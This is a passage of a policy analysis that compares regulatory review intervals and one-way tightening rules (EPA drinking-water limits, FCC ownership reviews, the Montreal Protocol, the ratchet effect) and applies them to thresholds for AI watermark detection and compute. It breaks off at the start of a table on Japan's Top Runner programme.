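US drinking-water law has for decades tied some limits to what laboratories can measure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a health goal for each contaminant, the level at which it expects no harm. It then sets the legal limit as close to that goal as feasible. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024), the notice of its latest general review, lists 22 chemicals whose limits were above their goals because laboratories could not measure lower levels when EPA wrote the rules. Twenty of them can cause cancer and have a goal of zero, a level no laboratory can verify.

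For these chemicals, EPA set the limit at the quantitation limit, the lowest level that ordinary laboratories can measure under routine conditions with acceptable precision and accuracy. The rule has the same form as the AI formula with a multiplier of 1:

limit = max(health goal, quantitation limit)

The resulting standard, however, does not update automatically. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review every standard at least once every six years and revise it "as appropriate". Each revision must maintain or increase the protection of health.

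In the fourth review, EPA looked for evidence that laboratories could now do better. It used three kinds:

- the lowest concentration that an approved method can distinguish from a blank sample with 99 per cent confidence
- the lowest levels that laboratories actually reported in routine monitoring
- the results of proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse prepared samples

EPA kept its procedure for calculating quantitation limits unchanged, so a lower figure would reflect better measurement rather than a new definition. It found that 17 of the 22 chemicals could have a lower quantitation limit but chose none of them for revision.

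The earlier reviews did little more. The first covered 69 rules, according to EPA's *Six Year Review of Drinking Water Standards*. In the second, EPA examined 71 rules in detail and picked four as candidates for revision. In the third, it examined 76 and picked eight.

| Review completed | Rules examined in detail | Candidates for revision | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 69 | 1 | Revised in 2013 |
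| 2010 | 71 | 4 | EPA dropped two in 2017 and two in 2024 |
| 2017 | 76 | 8 | EPA was still drafting a proposal in July 2024 |
| 2024 | 73 | 0 | – |

Only the first of the four reviews had led to a finished revision by the 2024 notice. That revision dealt with bacteria, so no review has tightened any of the 22 chemical limits that depended on measurement. Most of those limits date from 1987 to 1992.

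EPA's main reason was that lower limits would help few people. The limit for benzene is 5 micrograms per litre, and EPA used 0.5 as its benchmark for what laboratories can now measure. Only 83 water systems, or 0.16 per cent, had average levels above the benchmark. For 27 of the 31 chemicals EPA checked this way, fewer than 0.5 per cent of systems exceeded the chemical's benchmark.

Two industrial solvents, trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene, are harder cases. Average levels exceeded 0.5 micrograms per litre, a tenth of the legal limit, in water systems serving 12.8 million people for trichloroethylene and 15.8 million for tetrachloroethylene. EPA had made both chemicals candidates for revision in 2010. It dropped them in 2024 because it expected only minimal health gains, it had more urgent work, and new rules would burden the states.

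An automatic formula would have made much of that work unnecessary, and could have tightened all 17 limits. Whether that would have been better depends on the benefits, which the formula doesn't measure. Water companies would have had to meet lower limits for many chemicals that are almost never present, and perhaps pay for more sensitive tests. An AI statute could tighten its limit only if the tool has improved and auditors also find enough untraceable outputs for a stricter limit to matter.

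A health goal, the lowest level that laboratories can measure reliably, and a legal limit can all differ, as they do for cyanide. A 2010 health assessment supports a goal of 4 micrograms per litre, and laboratories could measure reliably down to about 50, but the legal limit is still 200. With a goal of 4, the formula would have set the limit at 50. EPA decided to wait because of gaps in the evidence, even though systems serving about 8.1 million people had average levels above 50.

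### What happened to the 2024 PFAS limits

The most important recent limits based on quantitation came from a new rule, EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), rather than from a six-year review. The rule covers six PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals. For two of them, PFOA and PFOS, the health goal is zero, but the limit is 4 parts per trillion, which Morgan Lewis' *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) notes is the quantitation limit. Three others have individual limits of 10 parts per trillion, and a separate formula covers mixtures.

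A change of government soon put the rule in doubt. According to the timeline in the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA announced in May 2025 that it would keep but delay the PFOA and PFOS limits and withdraw the others. In September it asked a federal appeals court to strike down those other limits, arguing that it had issued them without following the required public comment procedures. The court refused to do so without a full hearing, and heard arguments in September 2026.

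EPA also began to change the rule itself in May 2026. The *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would let water systems request two more years, until 2031, to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits. A companion proposal would repeal the requirements for the other PFAS. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026, so the 2024 requirements were still in force.

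The two limits set at the quantitation limit have survived so far, but a government can also weaken a limit by allowing more time to comply. If the extension takes effect, some water systems will have seven years. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* gives three years as the usual period, with up to two more under certain conditions. An AI statute that tightened its limits automatically would therefore need a notice period that is fixed and short. With reviews every two years and five years' notice, two newer limits would appear before the first one took effect.

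The dispute also tests how much protection a one-way rule gives. The Safe Drinking Water Act forbids revisions that reduce protection, but EPA argues in court that it adopted the limits improperly. If that argument succeeds, the limits could disappear without EPA having to justify a weaker revision. The same could happen to a one-way AI limit if the regulator made a procedural mistake when adopting it.

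### The Delaney Clause and contaminated meat

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, tightened without any review or formula. It prohibited the approval of any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. In practice, the ban applied only to amounts that chemists could detect. As their instruments went from detecting parts per million to detecting parts per billion and less, the ban came to cover residues that nobody could have found in 1958, though no official had decided that those smaller amounts were dangerous.

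The clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. EPA could allow a residue on raw crops after weighing its risks and benefits. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law treated it as a food additive and the clause applied. A pesticide could therefore be legal on fresh tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste, even if the cancer risk was tiny. The clause could also keep a new pesticide off the market while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use.

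In 1988, EPA tried to exempt negligible risks from the Delaney clause. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1992, in *Les v. Reilly*, because the clause's wording allowed no exceptions. EPA would then have had to ban many pesticide uses that it considered safe enough. Congress solved the problem with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the clause. Residues in both raw and processed food now have to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm".

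With a goal of zero, no multiplier and no review, the AI formula would work roughly like the Delaney Clause. The clause's effective limit fell as chemists became able to detect smaller amounts of a substance, even long after those amounts had stopped mattering much. A goal above zero, such as the 1 per cent in the example, sets a point where the tightening stops.

Anti-doping authorities had a similar problem with clenbuterol, a banned drug that some farmers illegally give to livestock. Any detectable amount counted as a positive test, and tests became sensitive enough to find traces from a meal of contaminated meat. At the 2011 under-17 football World Cup in Mexico, the drug appeared in 109 of 208 players' samples. FIFA attributed the results to contaminated meat and punished nobody. In 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency changed the reporting rule, and laboratories now treat a result of up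 to 5 nanograms per millilitre as an atypical finding, which leads to an investigation instead of an automatic charge.

The agency loosened its rule because the tests had improved. They had become sensitive enough to flag innocent people, since a laboratory could measure how much of the drug was present but not how it got there. AI attribution could have the same problem. If someone used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a photograph, a very sensitive detector might find the remains of a watermark. A rule that treated every detection as proof of an AI-generated picture would then lead to false accusations against honest photographers.

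### Separate numbers for finding and fixing methane leaks

The EU's 2024 Methane Regulation avoids part of this problem by separating what an instrument must be able to detect from what a company must repair. Oil and gas operators must survey their equipment for leaks. The European Commission must set minimum detection limits for the instruments in a separate act, based on the best available technology, but the repair levels are in the regulation itself. In the more sensitive of the two main types of survey, operators must repair above-ground leaks of at least 500 parts per million or 1 gram of methane an hour. In the less sensitive type, the levels are 7,000 parts per million or 17 grams an hour.

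Better instruments can therefore find smaller leaks without automatically creating a duty to repair them all. The Commission can require better detection while the repair levels stay the same, or legislators can lower those levels if smaller leaks turn out to matter. An AI law could likewise set two limits, one on the miss rate of an approved detector and one on the share of outputs a company may leave unmarked. Separate limits would keep a change in the detector from accidentally changing the company's allowance, which happens when a single limit covers both kinds of failure.

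### When the thing measured changes too

Benzene has not changed since 1987, so a laboratory that could measure it then still can. AI models, however, change every few months, and people keep finding new ways to remove watermarks. The miss rate can therefore rise even if the detector's developers have done nothing wrong, as it does at the third review in the example. A one-way rule suits a fixed chemical much better than AI outputs. If legislators still want one, they should at least suspend the limit whenever the reference tool cannot verify it.

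The detector also depends on the developer's cooperation, because it can only find a watermark that the developer has added. A laboratory can measure benzene in water without the water company's help. A weak watermark raises the measured miss rate, which raises the next limit, so the formula has to account for companies' incentive to weaken their watermarks.

EPA's three kinds of evidence would also work well for attribution tools. A detector's developer can show the faintest mark it finds under ideal conditions. Auditors can report what they achieve in ordinary work, and the independent body can send them prepared samples to test their accuracy. The formula should use the last two, because the quantitation limit in water law describes what ordinary laboratories can do, not what the best one can.

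Water law also regulates the treatment process when nobody can reliably measure a contaminant. There is no standard test for acrylamide, an impurity in some chemicals used to treat water, so water systems certify in writing that the products they use meet a specification. AI laws could do the same for explanations of a model's internal workings, for which a numerical limit makes little sense today. Mahale's proposal that companies run many defensible analyses and report how often the results agree would be one such requirement.

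For outputs that auditors can trace, the independent body could keep its old test sets and run the current detector on them at every review. Suppose the detector misses 8 per cent of outputs from new models but still only 4 per cent of those in the previous set. That means the new outputs are harder to trace, not that the detector has got worse. Before letting the limit rise to 12 per cent, reviewers could ask whether developers have weakened their marks.

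## Is two years the right interval between reviews?

Two years is a reasonable interval between full reviews of an AI threshold, if the new threshold takes effect soon after each review. In other fields, a single review has often taken longer than two years. An AI statute therefore has to set a deadline for finishing each review as well as a schedule for starting them.

### A model of the best interval

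A review costs money and staff time, but a threshold that nobody reviews drifts away from the right value. Let K be the cost of one review and T the number of years between reviews. Suppose that each review sets the threshold correctly, and that the harm from a badly fitting threshold then grows by c each year. The harm rises from zero to cT just before the next review, so it averages cT/2. The total cost per year is

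K/T + cT/2

Frequent reviews raise the first term and infrequent ones raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2K/c)

Suppose K is 4 and c is 2, with costs in millions of dollars. The best interval is then two years, and the total cost is $4 million a year. If the threshold drifts four times as fast, c rises to 8 and the best interval falls to one year.

Small mistakes in choosing T raise the annual cost only slightly. With K at 4 and c at 2, the annual cost is 4 for a review every two years, about 4.2 for one every 18 months, and 5 for one every year or every four years.

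Delay is more expensive. Suppose that reviewers gather their evidence today and the new threshold takes effect D years later. It is already D years out of date on its first day, so the yearly cost becomes

K/T + cT/2 + cD

A two-year delay in finishing reviews doesn't change the best interval between them, but it adds 4 a year in the example, which doubles the total. Shortening the delay by one year would save 2 a year, while holding reviews every year instead of every two years would add 1. A regulator with money to spare should usually spend it on finishing reviews faster rather than on holding more of them.

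### Where the model fails

The model assumes that drift is steady, but in AI it has not been. According to Cotra and Denain's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If harm followed that measure, the best interval would have dropped from two years to about nine months, and nobody choosing an interval in 2025 could have known that it would.

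A two-year interval can also be too slow for sudden changes. If, a week after a review, somebody publishes an easy way to strip watermarks, the old limit stays in place for almost two more years, plus the delay before the next one takes effect.

Harm may also accelerate, for example if each additional dangerous model outside the rules makes the others more useful to an attacker. Suppose harm grows with the square of the time since the last review, and reaches the same level after two years as in the first example. The best interval is then about 1.8 years, close to the earlier answer. But a four-year interval now costs 92 per cent more than the best one, compared with 25 per cent when harm grows steadily. If legislators don't know how harm grows, it is safer to review too often than too rarely.

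The most serious problem is that the model lets years with small losses make up for years with large ones, which makes no sense when the harm can't be undone, as with a successful biological attack. For that kind of hazard, legislators should decide on the longest gap between reviews they could tolerate in a bad case and ignore the average.

### Intervals proposed for AI

Researchers have mostly proposed intervals shorter than two years. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend reviewing compute rules at least once a year. Their reviews would cover the thresholds, the lists of controlled technologies, the methods for detecting violations, and whether the rules achieve their goals. They expect controls to err both by missing technologies that have become dangerous and by restricting ones that anybody can already buy.

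Sastry and colleagues suggest a possible model: the US list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government must review at least every two years. That precedent is discouraging, because the government opened one of these reviews in March 2020 and didn't publish the final changes until December 2024.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest quarterly or half-yearly updates to both the thresholds and the rules for counting compute. Developers can exploit the counting rules, for example by distilling a large model into a second one and reporting only the compute for the second. The paper proposes counting both. A regulator who discovers a trick like this would want to stop it within months.

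Neither paper compares the cost of reviews with the harm they prevent. In the model, if the rate of drift stays the same, a review must cost one sixty-fourth as much for the best interval to be three months instead of two years. That difference in cost is plausible for rerunning a test or closing a loophole in the counting rules, but not for a public consultation on whether the threshold still serves its purpose. An AI law could set different intervals for these two kinds of review. In the image-generator example, the independent body could retest the detector every three or six months, and the regulator could reconsider the formula every two years.

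Frontier models change a great deal in two years. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of 16.6 points a year, the best score on its capabilities index rises by about 33 points in that time, one and a half times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from 7 at the end of 2025 to 47 at the end of 2027. Knowledge about attribution tools can change even faster. The exact method for tracing answers to training data looked nearly perfect in 2025 but failed on full training runs a year later.

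A delay between evidence and enforcement widens the gap. With reviews every two years and a one-year delay, the evidence behind each threshold is three years old by the time the threshold is replaced. At Epoch's rate, the frontier would gain about 50 points in those three years. Yearly reviews with the same delay would reduce that to 33, as would keeping the two-year interval and removing the delay.

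### How long reviews have taken elsewhere

Most regulators with a fixed review interval have missed it, some by decades. The table gives one example from each of six fields.

| Rule | Required interval | Example | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US media ownership limits | 4 years (2 until 2004) | Review due in 2018 | 5 years | Court struck down parts in 2025 |
| US air-quality standards | 5 years | Lead, 1978 to 2008 | 30 years | Limit cut by 90 per cent |
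| US appliance efficiency standards | 6 years | Household refrigerators, 2011 to 2024 | About 12 years | Stricter standard |
| EU industrial-emissions documents | 8 years (a goal) | Large power plants, 2006 to 2017 | 11 years | Stricter emission limits |
| US export thresholds for computers | 6 months (a policy) | 1999 to 2002 | 5 increases in under 3 years | Threshold raised 95-fold |
| Montreal Protocol | 4 years at most | CFCs, 1987 to 1992 | 2 changes in 5 years | A 50 per cent cut became a full phase-out |

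### The US media ownership reviews

The closest precedent for a two-year cycle is the US Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) review of its limits on how many broadcasting stations one company can own. A 1996 act required the FCC to review those limits every two years and to repeal or modify any that no longer served the public interest. The 2002 review took 20 months and drew more than 520,000 comments (PBS, 2003). The FCC relaxed four limits, tightened one and left one unchanged (Ryan, Cohen and Fried, 2003, *FCC Overhauls Media Ownership Rules*). More than a year later, the new rules had still not gone into effect (Goldfarb, 2004, *FCC Media Ownership Rules*).

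Congress lengthened the interval to four years in 2004, but the delays got worse. The FCC finished the 2006 review in December 2007, then merged the 2010 review into the 2014 one and completed both in August 2016. Some broadcasters had asked the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit to abolish all the ownership limits because the reviews were so late. The court refused in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2016). It compared the request to "burning down the house to roast the pig", but warned that further delay might justify such a remedy.

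Lawsuits caused much of the lost time. *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules* (Scherer, 2021) describes 15 years in which the Third Circuit repeatedly sent the FCC's changes back, until the Supreme Court upheld the latest ones in 2021. *The Federal Communications Commission* (Figliola and Gallagher, 2022) reports that litigation also interrupted the 2018 review. The FCC finished that review in December 2023, a year after it had opened the next one.

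Another appeals court then struck down parts of the result in July 2025, as the FCC's *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025) recounts. The court also held that the review clause allows the FCC to loosen its limits but not to tighten them, which contradicts the Third Circuit's earlier reading. Congress could have settled this question in one sentence of the 1996 act, but more than 20 years later the courts had given opposite answers. An AI review clause should specify whether regulators may tighten the threshold, loosen it, or do either.

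The FCC's 2022 review did not come up for a vote until December 2026 (TALKERS, *FCC to Vote on Loosening Radio Ownership Caps*, 2026). The proposal would treat the existing limits as baselines that a company could exceed with case-by-case approval (Manfredi, *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules for Local TV, Radio*, 2026), and McLane considered it almost certain to pass (*FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*, 2026). Congress set the radio limits, such as eight stations per company in the largest markets, in 1996.

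Regular review did not make these numbers change any sooner than a cap that Congress had exempted from review. In 2004 Congress barred any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of US households, and it excluded that cap from the four-year review cycle. The FCC voted to repeal the cap in August 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) published the repeal in November. Critics in Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) say the FCC lacks the authority to repeal it.

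The FCC had to decide whether each limit was still "necessary in the public interest", which meant weighing competition, local programming and the diversity of viewpoints, so every review reopened the whole political argument. A reviewer who only had to check whether a detector's miss rate had changed would have much less to argue about. But someone would still occasionally have to decide whether the miss rate was the right thing to measure, and that review could easily become as slow as the FCC's.

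The FCC's timetable for a separate biennial review of telecommunications rules shows how little slack a two-year cycle leaves. *Commission Seeks Public Comment in 2016 Biennial Review of Telecommunications Regulations* (2016) opened that year's round in November. If everything went to plan, staff would report by about May 2017 and the FCC would propose changes by about October. It would then have to consult on them and adopt final rules, with the 2018 round only months away.

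### Air quality and appliances

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years. EPA has a better record with these reviews than with its six-yearly drinking-water reviews, partly because anyone can sue when it misses a deadline. An environmental group took EPA to court over the lead limit, which had not changed since 1978. A judge ordered a new review, and in 2008 EPA cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre.

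EPA set its first limits on fine particles in 1997 and completed reviews of them in 2006, 2012, 2020 and 2024. The gaps of nine, six, eight and four years are irregular but much shorter than the one for lead. EPA lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. The first areas that EPA found in breach of the 2012 limit had until the end of 2021 to meet it, about a year after EPA completed its next review. In the model, D is nine years and T is eight for the 2012 limit.

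The Department of Energy was even slower with efficiency standards for appliances. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had fallen due, some by 15 years. It cited an estimate that the delays for just four kinds of product would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. Later in 2007, Congress required the department to revisit each standard within six years and either propose a stricter one or explain why none was needed. By 2020 the department was behind again on about 25 categories of product, and states and advocacy groups sued. A settlement in 2022 set new dates for most of those products.

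The appliance law is also a one-way rule, because the department cannot adopt a standard that allows more energy use than the old one. An appeals court enforced this in 2004, when the department tried to replace a new standard for air conditioners with a weaker one. The rule protects the numerical limit better than the definitions it depends on. In 2020 the department kept the limit on water flow from showerheads but decided that each nozzle in a multi-nozzle shower counted as a separate showerhead. A shower with four nozzles could then use four times as much water. The next administration reversed the decision a year later. A one-way limit on untraceable pictures would also have to protect its definition of a picture and its list of edits, or a regulator could loosen the limit without changing the percentage.

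### Industrial emissions and computer exports

The EU's system for industrial emissions resembles automatic tightening more closely than any of the US reviews does. Officials, companies and environmental groups collect emissions data from real plants and agree on what the best available techniques achieve. The European Commission turns the results into binding ranges, and national authorities must update each plant's permit within four years. The limits tighten because tighter ones have proved achievable, much as the AI formula would tighten thresholds based on a detector's measured performance.

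Collecting the evidence is slow, though. The Commission aims to update each document within eight years, but it did not replace the 2006 document for large power plants until 2017, and plants then had until 2021 to comply. The update for steel rolling and coating took 21 years. Regulators can wait for thorough data on a furnace that will run for decades, but they could not use a detector's results on image generators from 2011 to judge how it would perform on those of 2026.

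By contrast, reviews of US export controls on computers were frequent and led to prompt changes. Exporters needed government approval to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. In 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the threshold every six months. By early 2002 the government had raised it in five steps, from 2,000 million to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second. If computer speeds had doubled every 18 months, that would explain only about a threefold increase. Officials were also catching up with past progress and with a market where multi-processor machines had become ordinary business equipment.

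Congress had also required each increase to wait 180 days after the president reported it, so a new threshold took effect just as the next six-monthly review was due. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

The frequent reviews kept the number up to date, but the measure was becoming less useful. The Government Accountability Office (then called the General Accounting Office) concluded in 2000 that the control was ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers together to get the same performance. The government did not replace the measure until 2006. A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness if developers can get the same capability through distillation or by using more computing when the model runs, and changing the number every six months would not fix it.

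### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good example of a rule that tightened with the evidence. It first required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

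Under the treaty, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, while the member governments make the decisions. The governments meet every year, so they can act on an assessment without waiting for the next one, as they did in 1990 and again in 1992.

They can also act quickly. An "adjustment" to the schedule for a chemical already in the treaty binds every member six months after formal notification, without ratification by national parliaments. If governments can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, though they have never had to use one. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which does need ratification. An AI statute could likewise let the regulator change a number quickly but leave changes to the scope or metric to the legislature.

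Procedure is only part of the explanation. Only a few companies made most CFCs, and the largest had begun developing substitutes to sell instead. The technology panel included industry experts, who could say which uses could switch and how soon. Countries could ask for exemptions where no substitute existed, as they did for asthma inhalers, and a fund paid for the transition in poorer countries. Companies and governments therefore had less reason to fight each tightening than broadcasters had with the FCC.

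Scientists could also check compliance and attribute emissions without the companies' cooperation. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again, and a year later they used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

AI regulators would have some of these advantages. A few companies train most frontier models, and a working watermark costs little compared with a new refrigerant. But CFCs behave the same way every year, and governments agreed that their use should fall. Most would probably agree that the share of untraceable pictures should fall too, but even people who want regular reviews of compute thresholds disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. A faster procedure for changing them would only let governments reverse one another more often.

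### Reviews triggered by events

Instead of setting a fixed interval, the statute could define triggers, which are conditions that start a review whenever they occur. The EU's duty to update its compute threshold "when necessary" is too vague to work as a trigger. A usable trigger needs a number or a definite event, such as a change of two percentage points in the detector's miss rate, a doubling in the number of covered models, or a serious incident that investigators cannot trace to any system.

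We can use the model to compare the two approaches. We keep K at 4 and assume that a trigger starts a review as soon as the yearly harm from a badly fitting threshold reaches 4, and that the new threshold takes effect without delay.

| Growth in harm per year (c) | Review every 2 years: yearly cost | Review every 2 years: worst harm | Trigger: time between reviews | Trigger: yearly cost | Trigger: worst harm |
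|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 8 years | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 years | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 | 6 months | 10 | 4 |

On these numbers, the trigger is no better on average than the two-year calendar. When drift is fast, the burden of the extra reviews is as large as the harm they prevent. But the trigger keeps harm from exceeding 4, whereas harm reaches 16 under the calendar. That is a good reason to use triggers for hazards with a dangerous worst case, but a weak reason to use them for paperwork thresholds.

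A trigger works only if somebody keeps measuring the quantity it depends on. The retests every three or six months would do this for a detector's miss rate. Serious incidents are less satisfactory triggers because the harm has already happened, and public pressure may push the review towards the cause of that incident. Some bad thresholds also never cause an incident that would trigger a review, such as a limit so strict that small companies stop offering image generators.

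A calendar review would still find that kind of problem, so the two approaches work best together, with a review every two years or when a trigger occurs, whichever comes first. US law already combines them for some commercial heating and cooling equipment. The engineering society ASHRAE regularly updates a model standard for buildings. When ASHRAE tightens the efficiency levels for such equipment, the Department of Energy normally has 18 months to adopt them nationally, or 30 months if it wants stricter ones. Even if ASHRAE does nothing, the department must review its own standards every six years.

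For an AI threshold, 18 months would be too long. A triggered review could cover only the number that changed and end within six months, which is how long an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes to come into force. To spare companies constant revisions, the statute could require at least six months between changes, except in emergencies. If the regulator missed its deadline, the formula could set the new limit from the latest published test. The FCC's limits had no default, so every late review left the old numbers in force.

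## Would automatic tightening discourage better tools?

Automatic tightening can discourage a company from improving attribution tools if its improvements make its own limit stricter. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is weaker, and may even reverse, when companies compete or outsiders build the tools.

### The ratchet effect in planned economies

A Soviet factory that met or exceeded its target received higher targets in later years, so its manager had less reason to maximize current output (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a factory whose managers know how its performance will affect later targets.

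In a simple model of this kind, the factory earns a bonus b for each unit above its target and loses b for each unit below. Each unit above the target raises next year's target by a fraction λ of a unit, and each unit below lowers it by the same fraction. If the factory discounts future money at a rate r, producing one extra unit this year is worth

b × r / (r + λ)

With r at 10 per cent and λ at 0.5, the extra unit is worth only a sixth of the bonus.

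A one-way rule is much harsher. If the factory produces one extra unit this year and then returns to normal, it earns a single bonus of b, but its target stays half a unit higher permanently. That costs it 0.5b a year, or 5b in total in today's money.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies planners who don't commit to later terms and don't know whether a factory is highly productive. A highly productive factory earns more if the planners think it is probably less productive, so it may hold back in the first period to mislead them. The planners may then pay a higher bonus at the start than would make sense in a single period, to get the factory to reveal how productive it is.

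An ordinary review every two years resembles Freixas and colleagues' model, because the company has to guess how the regulator will respond to good results. Automatic tightening is closer to Weitzman's model. A published formula removes the guesswork but not the ratchet effect, because the company can calculate exactly how much its threshold will tighten if its tools improve.

### A developer with a better detector

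Suppose a company builds a better detector for its own watermark shortly before a review. In this example, with invented numbers, using the detector secretly is worth $2 million in each two-year period, because it helps the company find faults in its marking. Publishing the detector raises that to $5 million, because some customers pay more for traceable pictures. But if the company publishes before the review, the formula produces a stricter limit, which costs the company $12 million in the second period. The company values a dollar in the second period at 90 cents today.

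| Choice | First period | Second period | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish before the review | $5m | $5m − $12m | −$1.3m |
| Use secretly, publish after the review | $2m | $5m | $6.5m |
| Never publish | $2m | $2m | $3.8m |

The company does best by hiding the detector until the review is over. In general, it publishes early only if

G > δK

where G is the extra first-period income from publishing, K is the cost of the stricter limit and δ is the value today of a dollar in the second period. Here G is 3 and δK is 10.8. The company would publish early if the stricter limit cost it less than about $3.3 million.

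It would also publish early if somebody else was likely to release an equally good detector before the review, since the limit would then tighten anyway. With these numbers, the chance of that would have to be above 72 per cent.

K depends partly on the formula for the limit. If the limit is 1.5 times the miss rate, and the new detector cuts that rate from 10 to 4 per cent, the share of outputs that the company may leave unmarked falls from about 5.6 to 2.1 per cent. If the limit is a fixed margin above the miss rate, that share hardly changes, which removes most of the penalty for building a better detector.

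Companies also hold back tools that no limit depends on. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. One reason for the delay was a survey in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a watermark would put them off. In the example, such a reaction would make G negative, and the company would withhold the tool even under a static rule. OpenAI didn't introduce a text watermark until 2026, the year the EU's marking duty took effect, which suggests that a legal duty can get companies to release tools that customers don't ask for.

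### When a stricter limit helps the leader

A company with the best tool may want a stricter limit if its rivals would find that limit harder to meet. In the example, publishing early would pay if the company also gained at least $8.7 million of business from rivals because of the new limit.

Puller (2006) modeled the two incentives together in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. A regulator announces an environmental standard, companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieved. With a single company, investment in innovation fell to zero, compared with 0.12 on the model's scale when the regulator promised not to revise the standard. With two competitors, it was 0.08 with revision and 0.10 without. A company that held back risked its competitor innovating and bringing about a standard that only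 the competitor could meet cheaply.

The numbers depend on the equations that Puller chose, but real companies have behaved this way. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger rules.

The advantage disappears if rivals can copy the innovation. In Puller's model, innovation halved to 0.04 when 40 per cent of each company's progress leaked to the other, and it stopped at 80 per cent. This is a problem for attribution tools because auditors need a tool's details to check it, and publishing those details helps rivals copy it.

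A patent prevents others from copying a tool, but it can also let the owner profit from a rule that relies on the tool. In 1991 the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. Before choosing a reference tool, an AI regulator should therefore require the tool's owner to disclose any patents and agree licence terms.

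Evidence from workplaces also suggests that the ratchet effect is avoidable. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in experiments that the effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost vanished with it. But an AI company can't change regulators as easily as a worker can change jobs. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) analysed nine annual surveys and found that targets rose after good performance. Even so, managers who had done well found their next target easier to reach, especially where employers could make credible long-term commitments. A formula can copy those employers by tightening the limit by less than the tools have improved.

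### Limits set before the technology exists

A legislature can order a result that nobody can yet achieve, instead of waiting for better tools. This is called technology forcing, and US car emissions are a well-measured case. In 1970 Congress required 90 per cent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976.

In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) counted 2,098 successful patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, a period with few new requirements. They rose again as California and then Congress tightened the rules. Lee and colleagues also compared patenting with the estimated cost of the equipment each car needed, allowing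 for general trends in car patents. The two rose together in 1970–73 and 1990–93, when Congress passed its most demanding laws.

Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had taken the money from other research. But new cars eventually emitted over 95 per cent less of these pollutants, even though Lee Iacocca and other car executives had warned that the 90 per cent target could stop production.

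The companies also won repeated delays. The hydrocarbon deadline moved to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, explains that companies could exploit a deadline by not investing in time, because enforcing the rule may then be so costly to society that the government backs down.

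Automatic tightening gives a company a reason to hide a tool that works, rather than to claim that no tool can work, as technology forcing does. The tightening formula also creates less demand for new tools than the car law did, because the limit moves only after a tool has improved. A statute could add some of that demand by announcing a date for reaching the long-term goal, if the regulator were willing to enforce it.

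### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan has based efficiency standards for cars and appliances on the most efficient model on the market in each category. Officials adjust that model's efficiency for expected technical progress and make the result a target for the whole industry, usually three to ten years ahead. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can still offer some less efficient models.

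| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
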